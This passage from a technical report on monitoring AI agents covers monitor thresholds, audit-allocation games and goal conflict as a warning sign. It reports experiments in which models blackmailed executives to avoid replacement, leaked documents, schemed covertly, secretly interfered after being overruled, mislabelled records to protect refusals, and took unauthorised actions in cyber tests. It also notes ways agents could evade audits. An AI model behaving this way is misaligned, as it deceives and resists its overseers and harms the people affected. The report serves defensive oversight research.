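All four methods assume that future benign actions resemble the recorded ones. This can fail because agents get new tools, staff give them new work, and the model's supplier updates it. Bista and colleagues show that the false positive rate is at most $\alpha+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance between old and new benign scores. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of scores. Even a small $\varepsilon$ can greatly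 increase a low false positive rate. A shift of one percentage point could raise it from 0.1% to 1.1%, or from 100 false alarms a day to 1,100.

Real shifts in benign data can roughly double the false alarm rate. Bista and colleagues set BERT's threshold for a 1% rate on legitimate emails from one collection, but the rate was 2.1% on emails from another. Gao tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to hijack an agent. Two monitors with a 10% target raised false alarms on 18.7% and 20% of test cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the first monitor would have had about a 1 in 570 chance of a rate that high or higher.

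The organisation should therefore recompute the threshold after any change to the monitor, using fresh benign records scored by the new version. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a team should check a threshold on its own traffic before trusting the alerts. Recomputing the threshold from recent unlabelled actions can bring the number of alerts back within budget, but doesn't improve the monitor's ranking of harmful actions.

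Siffer and colleagues' software updates its threshold continuously, and one version first subtracts a moving average of recent normal scores. This suits network traffic that changes over the day. It is riskier with an adaptive attacker, because an agent whose ordinary actions score a little higher each week would raise the threshold. Limiting how far the threshold can move without a person's approval would reduce that risk.

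### Actions from the same session

An agent's actions within a session resemble each other. If 2,995 benign records come from 30 sessions, they contain much less information than 2,995 independent records, so confidence calculated by assuming independence is too high.

False alarms also accumulate over a session. Gao calculates that at a false positive rate of 5% per action, a harmless session of ten actions has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the alarms are independent. At 0.1% per action, a session of 200 actions has an 18% chance.

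One remedy is to divide the allowed false alarm rate among the checks. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) does this for repeated checks on an AI service, allowing each of $m$ checks a rate of $\alpha/m$ to keep the rate for the whole series within $\alpha$. A limit of 1% per session of 200 actions allows 0.005% per action. Guaranteeing that rate with 95% confidence takes 59,914 independent benign actions.

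The other remedy is to treat each session as one unit and set the threshold from the sessions' highest scores. A 1% limit then needs 299 independent sessions. At 200 actions each, this is almost the same amount of data, but the actions within a session no longer have to be independent. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, uses whole machine histories in a similar way. After this change, its false alarm rates stayed below the 5% limit on both engine data sets it was tested on. Another data set had only two histories, and the method needed 19.

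### Rare contexts and hidden attacks

A single threshold for all actions can hide large differences in false positive rates between kinds of work. One of Gao's monitors raised false alarms on 2.7% of all benign cases but on 14.3% of those involving the messaging service Slack. Separate thresholds would fix this if each context had enough records. If an organisation has 40 past payments to new suppliers and sets the threshold at their highest score, it can be 95% confident only that the false positive rate is below 7.2%. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that if the highest score cannot give the required guarantee, no lower score can. The organisation could add records from similar kinds of action, but these may differ in ways that matter. For rare, high-stakes actions, it is simpler to review every one until there are enough records.

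Past records may also contain attacks that nobody noticed. These usually score high and push the threshold up. If the highest score among 2,995 truly benign actions is 80 and one hidden attack scored 95, the threshold becomes 95 and similar attacks pass. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) likewise finds that contamination tends to reduce detection rather than cause more false alarms.

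Most of the highest scores probably belong to harmless actions, so deleting them all would make the threshold too low. The paper proposes labelling a small number of the most suspicious records, such as 50, and removing only those that prove harmful. A larger sample also helps, because with 100,000 records the threshold is the 84th highest score, and one hidden attack moves it by only one place.

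The way an organisation confirms that records are benign can also skew the sample. Bista and colleagues note that confirmed cases often come from items a system cleared automatically or an analyst happened to review. If the sample contains only actions that an earlier monitor scored low, it lacks the harmless actions that look suspicious, and the new threshold will cause too many alarms.

### Separate thresholds for each level of stakes

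A contextual risk score already includes the stakes, so one threshold on that score treats them consistently if the expected losses are accurate. Where they are doubtful, the organisation can apply separate suspicion thresholds to each level of stakes. If level $g$ has $n_g$ benign actions a day and a false positive rate of $\alpha_g$, the rates have to fit the audit budget $B$:

$$\sum_g n_g\,\alpha_g\le B.$$

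A uniform rate of 0.1% spends most of the budget on low-stakes actions, because they are the most common. Suppose the organisation's 100,000 daily actions include 1,000 with high stakes and 9,000 with medium stakes. A uniform rate would give these levels one false alarm and nine, leaving 90 for the low-stakes actions. The organisation could divide the same 100 audits as follows:

| Stakes | Benign actions a day | False positive rate | False alarms a day | Benign records needed |
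|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 59 |
| Medium | 9,000 | 0.3% | 27 | 998 |
| Low | 90,000 | 0.026% | 23 | 11,721 |

This division also suits the available data, because the strictest limit applies to the most common actions, which supply the most records. The rarest level needs only 59 records, whereas a limit of 0.1% would require 2,995. The 95% confidence applies to each limit separately. To be 95% confident that all three hold at once, the organisation can allow each limit a third of the 5% risk of error, which requires just over a third more records.

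The best way to divide the allowance depends on how much each extra false alarm improves the catch rate at each level. The organisation cannot estimate this from benign data alone, so it has to make some assumption about attackers.

### Planning for the worst plausible attacker

Without assumptions about the attacker, the worst case is that its actions always score below the threshold, so the catch rate is zero whatever the threshold. If the attacker can only imitate the benign distribution, the catch rate equals the false positive rate, as it would if reviewers chose actions at random. Neither case helps to choose between monitors.

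A more useful assumption limits how far an attacker can lower its scores. Suppose known attacks score 4 standard deviations above the benign average, and experts think an attacker could lower this to 2 but no further without giving up the attack. Suppose also that a missed attack causes a loss of 100 at high stakes, 40 at medium and 10 at low. With a uniform rate of 0.1%, the threshold catches 14% of attacks at every level, so an attacker who chooses high-stakes actions causes an expected loss of 86. With the separate thresholds in the table, the catch rates are 64%, 23% and 7%, and the largest expected loss is 36. The conclusion that high-stakes actions should have a lower threshold is fairly robust, but the figure of 36 depends on the experts' guess.

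### Synthetic attacks

An organisation can write artificial attacks, or have a model generate them, and measure how many the monitor catches. This gives a good estimate of the catch rate for real attacks only if their scores are similar to those of the artificial ones.

Synthetic data can differ from real data in ways that are easy to miss. Bista and colleagues dropped one synthetic set of supposed phishing emails after an audit showed that it tested weaknesses in email software instead. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* used synthetic agent sessions from a single generator, and surface content alone was nearly enough to separate the attacked sessions from the others. A monitor could score well on such data by recognising patterns specific to the generator. The paper recommends more varied attack text and harmless examples built from the same templates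 as the attacks.

*OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting insider threats, addresses a different weakness, which is that fake logs written directly by a language model may contradict each other. It uses a fixed simulation to generate the events and their labels, and uses language models only for the wording. This makes the records consistent, but it doesn't ensure that the simulated insiders behave like real ones.

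Synthetic attacks are therefore better evidence that a monitor is weak than that it is strong. A monitor that misses crude artificial attacks will probably miss careful ones too. Synthetic attacks are also useful for comparing thresholds, provided the organisation keeps some kinds of attack out of the design process and tests on those.

### Reporting a range of catch rates

Even with real attacks, a catch rate estimated from few examples is imprecise. Anthropic's classifier caught 83% of 52 real dangerous actions, but given sampling error alone, a true catch rate anywhere from about 70% to 91% is plausible. Tong and colleagues' NP-ROC bands show this uncertainty as a lower and an upper bound on the catch rate for each limit on the false positive rate. Computing the bounds requires harmful examples held out from the monitor's training, and the bounds are valid only if future attacks come from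 the same distribution as those examples.

Catch rates can differ between kinds of attack by much more than sampling error. At a 5% limit, Gao's combined monitors caught 64% of high-stakes requests in one data set and predicted 72% of a model's refusals in another, but caught only one of 38 hijacking cases in AgentDojo. Another monitor caught none of the 38, although it ranked an unsafe attempt above a safe one 92% of the time. An organisation should therefore report the catch rate separately for each kind of attack, with the lowest result as prominent as the average. It should also state how far it assumes an attacker can lower the risk scores.

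Random audits of actions that score below the threshold can estimate missed harm without artificial attacks. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) weights each error that an audit finds by the inverse of its chance of being audited, so an error found when auditing 1 in 1,000 actions counts as 1,000 errors. This works well for common mistakes but not for rare ones. If 0.17 harmful actions a day pass among 99,600 unflagged ones, and reviewers check 20 of those at random each day, they will find a harmful action about once every 80 years.

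## Simulated contests between auditors and adaptive attackers

Records of benign activity do not show how an attacker would respond to an audit rule, so researchers simulate attacks by combining real alert logs with invented attackers. They choose what each attack is worth, and a program then finds the most profitable attack against each audit policy. Most of this work concerns hospital records, network intrusions and card fraud, where false alarms far outnumber attacks, as they probably do for AI agents.

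### Random audit orders for hospital records

On a typical workday, staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center open patient records about 1.8 million times and set off more than 30,000 alerts, far more than its privacy officials can check. Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, used 28 days of these logs to compare audit policies. They looked for accesses in which the employee and patient shared a surname, department or address, or lived within half a mile of each other. Some accesses met several conditions, so they sorted the alerts into seven types, which together averaged about 420 a day.

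The auditor's policy sets a cap on the audits for each alert type and a probability for each order of working through the types. Each day the auditor draws an order, audits alerts of the first type up to its cap, and moves on to the next type until the budget runs out. Attackers know the caps and probabilities, but not which order the auditor will draw. Each attacker opens the record with the highest expected gain, or opens none.

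A small synthetic test illustrates such a policy with four alert types, an average of 19 alerts a day and a budget of two audits. The best policy caps each type at one audit, so drawing an order amounts to choosing two types. It chooses the most valuable type on 64% of days and the least valuable on 38%. Without audits, the test's five attackers would gain 18.9 in total. Two audits reduce this to 12.3, and with eight audits the attackers lose slightly on average. The first two audits lower the total by 3.3 each, but going from 18 to 20 lowers it by only 0.35 per extra audit.

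For the hospital test, the researchers sampled 50 employees and 50 patients and assumed every employee was willing to attack. An employee gained 10 to 27 from an undetected attack, depending on its type, lost 15 if caught, and lost 1 for any attempt. The researchers compared their policy with three simpler ones: a fixed order that put the most valuable types first, a random order with their own caps, and random caps with the best order for those caps. Their policy reduced the auditor's loss to zero at 90 audits a day, meaning no employee could profit from an attack. The simpler policies did significantly worse, and the fixed order tended to do very poorly.

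The alert counts help explain why. The four most valuable types produce about 91 alerts on an average day. An auditor who checks them all before moving on will often use up 90 audits without reaching the other three types, so an employee can open a neighbour's record with little risk. In a second test, on 1,000 credit applications, the fixed order also did poorly, and the full policy could reduce the loss to zero. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026), which models an auditor and an AI developer, gives another example in which auditing in proportion to harm is not the best allocation.

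The zero-loss result depends heavily on the penalty. With these payoffs, an attack worth 27 stops being profitable when the audit probability reaches 62%, and one worth 10 when it reaches 36%. Auditing all seven types at such rates would take about 180 audits on an average day. The figure of 90 therefore probably also reflects which alerts the sampled employees could trigger and how much the daily counts varied. Without a penalty, which is the safer assumption for AI agents, the same calculation gives about 390 audits for 420 alerts.

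### Warning the attacker

An auditor can also use the threat of a penalty by warning people before they act. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies a system that sometimes responds to a suspicious request by warning the user that the access may be investigated and letting them withdraw the request.

Suppose an attacker gains 100 from a successful attack and loses 100 if caught, and the auditor can check 30% of suspicious requests. Without warnings, the attacker gains on average by attacking, so the attacker goes ahead and succeeds 70% of the time. Now suppose the system warns 60% of requesters, and the auditor checks half of the warned requests and none of the others. A warned attacker gains nothing on average by continuing. If warned attackers withdraw, attacks succeed only 40% of the time, with the same number of audits.

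Using more than 10 million accesses at Vanderbilt, the researchers found that warnings consistently improved the auditor's results, even when their model accounted for the harm of scaring off honest users. The method would backfire against an agent that faces no penalty, because the agent would ignore the warnings and could tell from the absence of one that nobody would check.

### Training attacker and defender against each other

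The 2018 method fixes the probability of each audit order before any alerts arrive and plans for a single period. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) lets both sides react as events unfold. In each half-hour period, ordinary activity sets off false alarms. The attacker sees these alarms, knows the defender's policy and past checks, and chooses attacks within a limited budget. The defender sees only how many alerts of each type are waiting and decides how many of each to check. An attack fails if the defender checks any of the alerts it caused.

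There are far too many possible policies to list, so the researchers build up a small collection for each side:

1. Each side starts with a policy that divides its budget evenly.
2. A linear program finds each side's best random mix of the policies it has so far.
3. For each side, a neural network learns a new policy by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning, aiming to do as well as possible against the opponent's current mix.
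4. The new policies join the collections, and the process repeats from step 2 until neither side gains much from another policy.

This usually took fewer than 15 rounds. Keeping the old policies helps because a defender who responds only to the latest attack may forget how to stop earlier ones. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) describes an intrusion game in which costs kept rising and falling when reinforcement learning repeatedly responded to the opponent's current strategy.

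Tong, Laszka and colleagues tested their method on recorded network traffic that contained seven kinds of attack. Suricata, an open-source intrusion detector, generated the alerts. The researchers multiplied the false alarms by 100, to about 92,000 per period, to imitate a larger network. The defender could check between 500 and 1,500 of them, or at most 1.6%. The researchers report that the learned policy did 50% better than dividing the budget evenly among alert types. The even division did much better than following Suricata's built-in priorities.

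Suricata's top priority level alone produced about 48,000 false alarms per period, so a defender who followed the built-in order would never have reached the next level. Four of the seven attacks raised no alerts at the top level, which means an attacker could use them without any risk of detection.

The learned policy also benefited from attacks that raised many alerts. A password-guessing attack raised 1,230 alerts of a type that had about 7,200 false alarms, so checking ten at random gives a 79% chance of detection. An attack on a web application raised only six alerts, and the same chance of detection requires about 370 checks. A harmful action by an AI agent might raise a single flag. The defender would then have to check 79% of all flags of that type for the same chance of detection, and a 1% budget would be much less effective than in this test.

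The second case study used about 285,000 card transactions, of which fewer than 500 were fraudulent. The defender faced about 96 false alarms per period and could check 10 to 30 alerts. The learned policy usually reduced losses by at least 25% compared with the alternatives. These included the 2018 method and an earlier one from *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization*, by Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues. The earlier method checks every alert of one type before moving to the next. Both of these game-theoretic methods sometimes did worse than dividing the budget evenly. The 2019 paper attributes this to their planning for one period at a time, while the attacker could adapt from one period to the next.

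### Larger budgets and better training

Chavali, Gupta and Saxena (2022), in *SAC-AP*, kept this framework but replaced the learning algorithm with one that also rewards a policy for staying random. They used the same two case studies and reported lower losses than the 2019 method:

| Case study | Alerts checked per period | Reduction in loss compared with the 2019 method |
|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 10 | 20.5% |
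| Card fraud | 20 | 14.6% |
| Card fraud | 30 | 7.2% |
| Network intrusion | 500 | 20.8% |
| Network intrusion | 1,000 | 17.1% |
| Network intrusion | 1,500 | 4.5% |

The advantage shrinks as the budget grows, perhaps because a few badly placed audits matter less when there are more audits overall. The hospital test differed at the low end of its budget range. With 20 audits, a random order did almost as well as the full policy, because the best caps allowed audits of only three types and the order made little difference. A random draw may therefore be good enough for a very small budget if the caps are sensible.

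The percentages in the table are hard to interpret because the new algorithm trained both the attacker and the defender. A lower loss could mean that the defender improved or that the attacker learned less well. Testing every defence against the strongest attacker that any method can find would distinguish these two explanations.

### When the defender is wrong about the attacker

A defender rarely knows how much effort an attacker can make. In the 2019 intrusion tests, the defender prepared for an attacker with 120 minutes, while the real attacker had 60 or 180. The defender's loss was only about 5% higher than if it had prepared for the correct time. In the fraud tests, the loss rose by less than 10%, and by less than 3% when the defender slightly underestimated the attacker's budget.

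The defender can also be wrong about how the attacker chooses attacks. The researchers tried one attacker that spread its budget evenly and another that greedily picked the most damaging attacks. The learned policy remained the best in the intrusion tests. But against the greedy attacker in the fraud tests, the 2018 method beat it by 8% with a small defence budget and by 13% with a large one. Preparing for a strong attacker can therefore give worse results when the real one is simpler. The opposite mistake did more harm, as a fully optimising attacker made the 2018 method nearly 18% worse with the large budget. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) likewise warns that assuming attackers follow simple rules can be highly damaging to the defender.

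### Agents that change gradually

The attackers described so far look for the best response to a policy. An AI agent that learns from audits during training may instead change its behaviour in small steps and never reach the best response. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) studies this problem in simulated teams of agents that share a reward for every completed task. Any agent that witnesses an unsafe task can stop it by reporting it, but the team then loses the reward. An auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent.

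Suppose each task has $k$ witnesses, and every agent independently stays silent with the same probability $p$. If the tasks are worth $B$ in total and the expected fines for complete silence add up to $D$, the team's expected reward is

$$J(p)=Bp^k-Dp.$$

Let $B=1$, $D=1.5$ and $k=4$. Always reporting earns 0, which is better than the −0.5 earned by complete silence. But if a silent team starts reporting 10% of the time, its reward falls to about −0.69, because each task has four chances of being stopped while the fines drop by only a tenth. Training therefore pushes the team back towards silence. A team moves towards reporting only if it starts out silent less than about 72% of the time.

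One remedy is to concentrate the audits. If one group of agents faces large enough fines, it learns to report unsafe tasks regardless of what the others do. Its reports stop the tasks it witnesses, so other agents no longer gain by staying silent about them, and the next group needs fewer audits. In games on 24 different networks of witnesses, the researchers compared this plan with one that maximised the lowest ratio of fines to gains for any coalition of agents. With the same budget and total expected fines, the concentrated plan reduced the share of unsafe tasks completed by 42 percentage points. Another plan had an equally good ratio but spread its audits evenly, and 99.98% of unsafe tasks still went ahead.

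Even under the concentrated plan, only 22 of 192 runs kept unsafe completions below 1% while completing at least 90% of legitimate tasks. The experiment is still good evidence that audits can make honesty the choice with the highest reward without training agents to be honest. But because the agents were small neural networks in a one-step game, and the fines counted directly in their training reward, it is weak evidence about how many audits a large language model would need.

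### Limits of the simulations

Yan, Li and colleagues call their payoffs ad hoc and say they do not know how much their policy's advantage would change with other values. The 2019 study took its intrusion losses from a standard severity scale and its fraud losses from average transaction amounts. These values are better founded but still only approximate what an attacker wants.

The attackers can also choose only from a fixed list. The network recordings contained eight kinds of attack, but the researchers removed one that raised no alerts in Suricata, since no audit policy could have caught it. A real attacker would have good reason to choose that one. The reported losses therefore measure how well a defender chooses among alerts and exclude attacks that the detector misses. An AI agent that can write its own commands is less restricted and may find actions that fit none of the existing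 alert types.

The simulations also assume that attackers cannot change the number of false alarms. Yan, Li and colleagues argue that a hospital employee would lose more by manipulating this number than they could gain from a few undetected attacks. This argument is less convincing for an AI agent, which may be able to flood the audit queue with little effort.

Some newer models give the audited party more freedom over timing. In *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026), a regulated firm chooses when and how far to drift from the rules. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) models an intruder who advances while the defender is inactive, and compares three assumptions about what the intruder knows. Both still require someone to specify in advance what the attacker can do.

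## Experiments on goal conflict as a warning sign

Simulated attackers pursue whatever payoffs their designers give them, but researchers have also tested real language models in invented situations. Several of these experiments study *goal conflict*, which occurs when an agent's instructions or aims clash with what its operator now wants. If harmful actions are much more common in such situations, an auditor could raise an agent's risk score as soon as it enters one, before any of its actions looks suspicious.

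### The 2025 study

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study, published in June 2025, tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. In its best-known scenario, a model managed email for a fictional company, and its instructions gave it a goal, such as serving American interests. It then read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

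The researchers also tested the two pressures separately. When the company's direction clashed with the model's goal but nobody planned to replace the model, every model leaked confidential documents in at least some runs. When the company planned a replacement that shared the model's goal, models still used blackmail. In the control condition, with neither pressure, the models read the same compromising information but did not use it.

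A planned replacement can also count as a goal conflict, because an agent can usually do more for its goal if it stays in service. On that reading, harm occurred only under goal conflict. If the same were true in ordinary use, goal conflict would be a very strong warning sign.

### Replications and newer models

Later experiments found a weaker and less consistent effect. In *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, Hryszko (2026) reduced the blackmail scenario to a single exchange and ran it 200 times per model. Gemini 2.5 Pro took coercive action in 41.5% of runs, Grok-4 in 5.5%, Claude Opus 4 in 2% and GPT-4o in none. Hryszko suggests that the simpler scenario put less pressure on the models, and that developers had probably added safeguards since 2025.

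Hryszko did not test a version without conflict, but did change the tone of the instructions. When the instructions described the model as a trusted colleague of 18 months, Gemini's rate of harm fell from 41.5% to 19%, although its goal and the planned replacement stayed the same. An organisation therefore can't apply the rate of harm under conflict from one experiment to its own agents.

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) separately varied an agent's goal and the pressure on it across 400 simulated work tasks that an agent could complete honestly. For example, the goal might be to make the company depend on the agent, and the pressure might be a warning that failure would end its contract. With neither an explicit long-term goal nor pressure, models schemed (covertly pursued some other aim) in 22% to 32% of runs. Pressure alone added 2 to 8 percentage points, while an explicit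 long-term goal raised the rate to between 74% and 81%.

These rates are probably too high. Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed, and counted runs in which the scheming appeared only in the model's reasoning. An automated judge decided which runs counted as scheming. Against human labels, its reported accuracy and precision were both 83.03%, and it found every true case. This is possible only if it labelled every run in that check as scheming, including the about 17% that were honest by the human labels. The models tested, which included o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also old by 2026.

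*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest test of newer models. AI judges were given 18 records of a model refusing its operator's instructions on moral grounds, for example by declining to help with mass surveillance. Each judge had to say whether the model had followed its instructions, and the correct answer was always no. One version of the prompt included a warning that developers would use records marked "no" to train future models not to refuse, and the other left it out.

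| Judge | Wrong labels with the warning | Wrong labels without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 25.6% | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 22.2% | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 38.9% | 2.1 |

When the prompt reversed the consequence, so that the correct answer would protect refusals, Mythos Preview's error rate was 16.7% and Opus 4.8's was 3.3%. Because the records stayed the same, the stated consequence must have caused the difference. With the original warning, GPT-5.5 gave wrong labels 11.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1%. But Lynch and colleagues chose cases that Claude models tend to care about, so these figures can't be used to rank the developers.

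A trusted monitor does much the same job as these judges, so goal conflict can also distort the risk score. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, mainly because the model then usually declined to give a label. An organisation should define its labels precisely, avoid telling the monitor what consequences they will have, and have a person review any action the monitor declines to score.

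Current Claude models do far better than Opus 4 did on the original blackmail test, and Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail. However, Anthropic withheld full results from Haiku 4.5's system card, the report it published with the model, because the model often said it was being tested, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Training on similar scenarios can also suppress blackmail without making a model safer in other situations. Such training brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

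Lynch and colleagues also tested current models as agents in longer scenarios, with 20 runs per model. In one scenario, an AI company overruled the agent's objection to an experiment and told it to proceed. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs, secretly in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. Ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs combined, although most of them sometimes intervened openly. In another scenario, about a misleading safety claim, no model leaked confidential information in more than three of its 20 runs.

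Evidence of shutdown resistance also varies between models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most results for twelve other models in the same experiment may count against widespread resistance. An organisation should therefore estimate the effect of goal conflict separately for each model it uses, and repeat the estimate after an update.

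### Signs of conflict that a monitor can see

A monitor can't observe an agent's aims directly, but it can check for facts that would create a conflict.

| Sign | Where to find it | Example from the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory instructions | System prompt, later messages, policy documents | A founder orders a payment notice that his lawyer has told him not to send |
| Planned shutdown or replacement | Deployment schedule, messages the agent has read | An operator tells an agent to finish its work and shut down |
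| Blocked task | Refused tool calls, permission changes | An agent tries to email outside auditors and the system stops it |
| Overruled objection | The agent's earlier messages and the replies | A manager rejects an agent's concerns and limits where it can post |

The monitor also has to check whether the agent has seen the fact. A replacement date might affect what the agent does if it is in an email the agent has just read, but not if it is only in a calendar the agent never opened. Comparing the deployment schedule with a log of what each agent has read would identify the agents that have seen their replacement dates, without asking them anything.

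An agent can't easily hide these signs if it has no permission to edit the schedule or the logs. It can still avoid some of them, for instance by not attempting a task it expects the system to block. An outsider could also create false signs by sending agents fake shutdown notices, so the monitor should check such notices against the organisation's records.

Statements in the model's reasoning are a different kind of evidence, and the monitor should score them separately. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) studied how four reasoning models came to choose blackmail in the 2025 scenario. The researchers removed individual sentences from a model's reasoning, let it continue from that point, and repeated this until the same idea no longer came back. Removing statements about self-preservation made almost no difference to the final decision, while removing sentences that formed a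 plan had a larger effect. The planned replacement stayed in the prompt throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that the threat itself had no effect.

Ruan and colleagues found that models' reasoning didn't always match their actions. Some models reasoned about scheming but didn't act on it, especially when they were under pressure but had no explicit goal. Others took covert actions with no sign of scheming in their reasoning. A stated plan to deceive the operator should therefore raise an agent's risk score sharply, but the absence of one should lower it very little, because an agent can act covertly without stating a plan.

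### A hypothetical example

Bayes' rule turns a warning sign into a change in suspicion. If $H$ means that an action is harmful, $B$ that it is benign and $C$ that a conflict sign is present, then

$$\frac{P(H\mid C)}{P(B\mid C)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(C\mid H)}{P(C\mid B)}.$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as common the sign is before harmful actions as before benign ones.

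The hypothetical organisation described earlier has agents that take 100,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful. If a conflict sign were present before 20% of harmful actions and 2% of benign ones, figures chosen only for illustration, the likelihood ratio would be 10.

| Conflict sign | Harmful actions a day | Benign actions a day | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.2 | 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
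| Absent | 0.8 | 97,999 | 1 in 122,500 |

Actions with the warning sign are ten times as likely to be harmful as actions overall, but 9,999 of every 10,000 are still harmless. Reviewing all 2,000 that occur each day would take 100 hours at three minutes each. A reviewer who audited a random 100 of them a day would find a harmful action about once every 100 days, compared with once every 1,000 days if the 100 were drawn from all actions.

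The sign is more useful for deciding which flagged actions to audit first. The monitor flags about 400 actions a day. If conflict signs are as common among flagged actions as among others of the same kind, eight of the 400 would have one. About one in 49 flagged actions with a sign would be harmful, compared with one in 480 of all flagged actions. A reviewer with 100 audits who checks those eight first and chooses the rest at random would have a 32% chance of reaching the day's harmful action, compared with 21% when choosing all 100 at random.

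That assumption may fail if the monitor also reads the agent's messages. A shutdown notice might make the monitor more likely to flag an action, so that conflict signs are present in 10% of false alarms instead of 2%. The sign would then only double the odds that a flag is real, and about one in 240 flags with the sign would be real. The organisation can measure how often conflict signs appear in false alarms by using the ones its reviewers have already checked.

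### How large the ratio could be

The experiments measure how much more often harm occurs with a conflict than without one, which isn't quite the likelihood ratio. Call the measured ratio $r$, and let $\pi$ be the share of benign actions with a conflict sign. If harm is rare,

$$\frac{P(C\mid H)}{P(C\mid B)}\approx\frac{r}{1+\pi(r-1)}.$$

In the controlled experiments by Ruan and colleagues and by Lynch and colleagues, $r$ was between about two and four. With $r=3$ and $\pi=2\%$, the likelihood ratio is 2.9, and an action with a conflict sign has about a 1 in 35,000 chance of being harmful. The example's factor of ten is therefore optimistic compared with these experiments.

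In the 2025 study, no harm occurred in the control condition, so $r$ has no upper limit. However large $r$ is, the likelihood ratio can't exceed $1/\pi$. If every harmful action and 2% of benign ones followed a conflict, the ratio would be 50, and an action that followed a conflict would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of being harmful.

Benign data alone can therefore show when a sign is too common to be useful. If a fifth of benign actions follow a refused tool call, a refused call can't raise the odds of harm more than fivefold. Agents probably read about their own planned shutdown less often, so that sign could raise the odds more, but benign data can't show whether it does.

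### Objections

Critics can reasonably call the scenarios contrived. Lynch and colleagues found theirs by searching for failures, often adjusted the details to suit particular models, and warn that the results are not general rates for each model. A risk score needs only the ratio of the harm rates with and without a goal conflict, which would be unchanged if the search had raised both rates by the same factor. But Ruan and colleagues selected scenarios from runs in which the agent already had a long-term goal and a hint to pursue it. This probably favoured cases where the goal made a difference, so the true ratio could be smaller than the one they measured.

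A second problem is that the agents in some scenarios had few good ways to object. Hryszko describes an experiment by Gomez (2025) in which giving ten models a way to escalate their concerns reduced blackmail from 38.73% to 1.21% of runs. An agent that can escalate its concerns may therefore be much less dangerous under goal conflict. But alternatives don't remove the risk. When Lynch and colleagues let judges decline to give a label, Opus 4.8 still gave a wrong one in 16.7% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7%. An organisation could give its agents a way to escalate concerns and assign a higher risk score to an agent whose objection has already been rejected.

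A harder objection to answer is that nobody knows how often harm follows conflict in real use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs, and unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002%. These figures suggest that serious harm is rare, but they don't measure how often a conflict came before it. To estimate the likelihood ratio, an organisation would have to record how often a conflict came before confirmed harmful actions, and compare that rate with the rate in a random sample of benign actions.

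Confirmed cases are scarce even in very large searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan found four serious incidents. If the four were independent and none involved a goal conflict, the share of such incidents that follow a conflict could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. All four occurred in tests built by one partner, where a configuration error had connected the model to the internet, so they provide less information than four independent cases would.

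Those incidents also show that harm can occur without an evident conflict. The model was carrying out an assigned security exercise and had been told it was in a simulation. In a separate security test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and in nine of 43 runs it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). This kind of assignment doesn't by itself create a conflict between the agent and its operator.

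An agent can also do harm by following instructions. In a fraud scenario by Lynch and colleagues, a company founder asked the agent to help hide a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered company records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19 and GPT-5.4 in 17. A monitor that checked only for conflicts between the agent and the person instructing it would have missed these cases. A monitor that compared the founder's requests with his lawyer's written instructions might have caught some of them.

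For these reasons, the absence of a conflict sign should barely lower an action's score. In the hypothetical example, it reduces the probability of harm by only 18%, and four fifths of the harmful actions have no such sign.

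## Experiments on evaluation awareness as a warning sign

A monitor can often find a goal conflict in the organisation's own records. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's belief that it is being tested, is harder to observe because a monitor has to infer it from what the model writes or computes. This matters to auditors because an agent that acts differently when it believes it is being tested may have a good test record and still do harm in real work.

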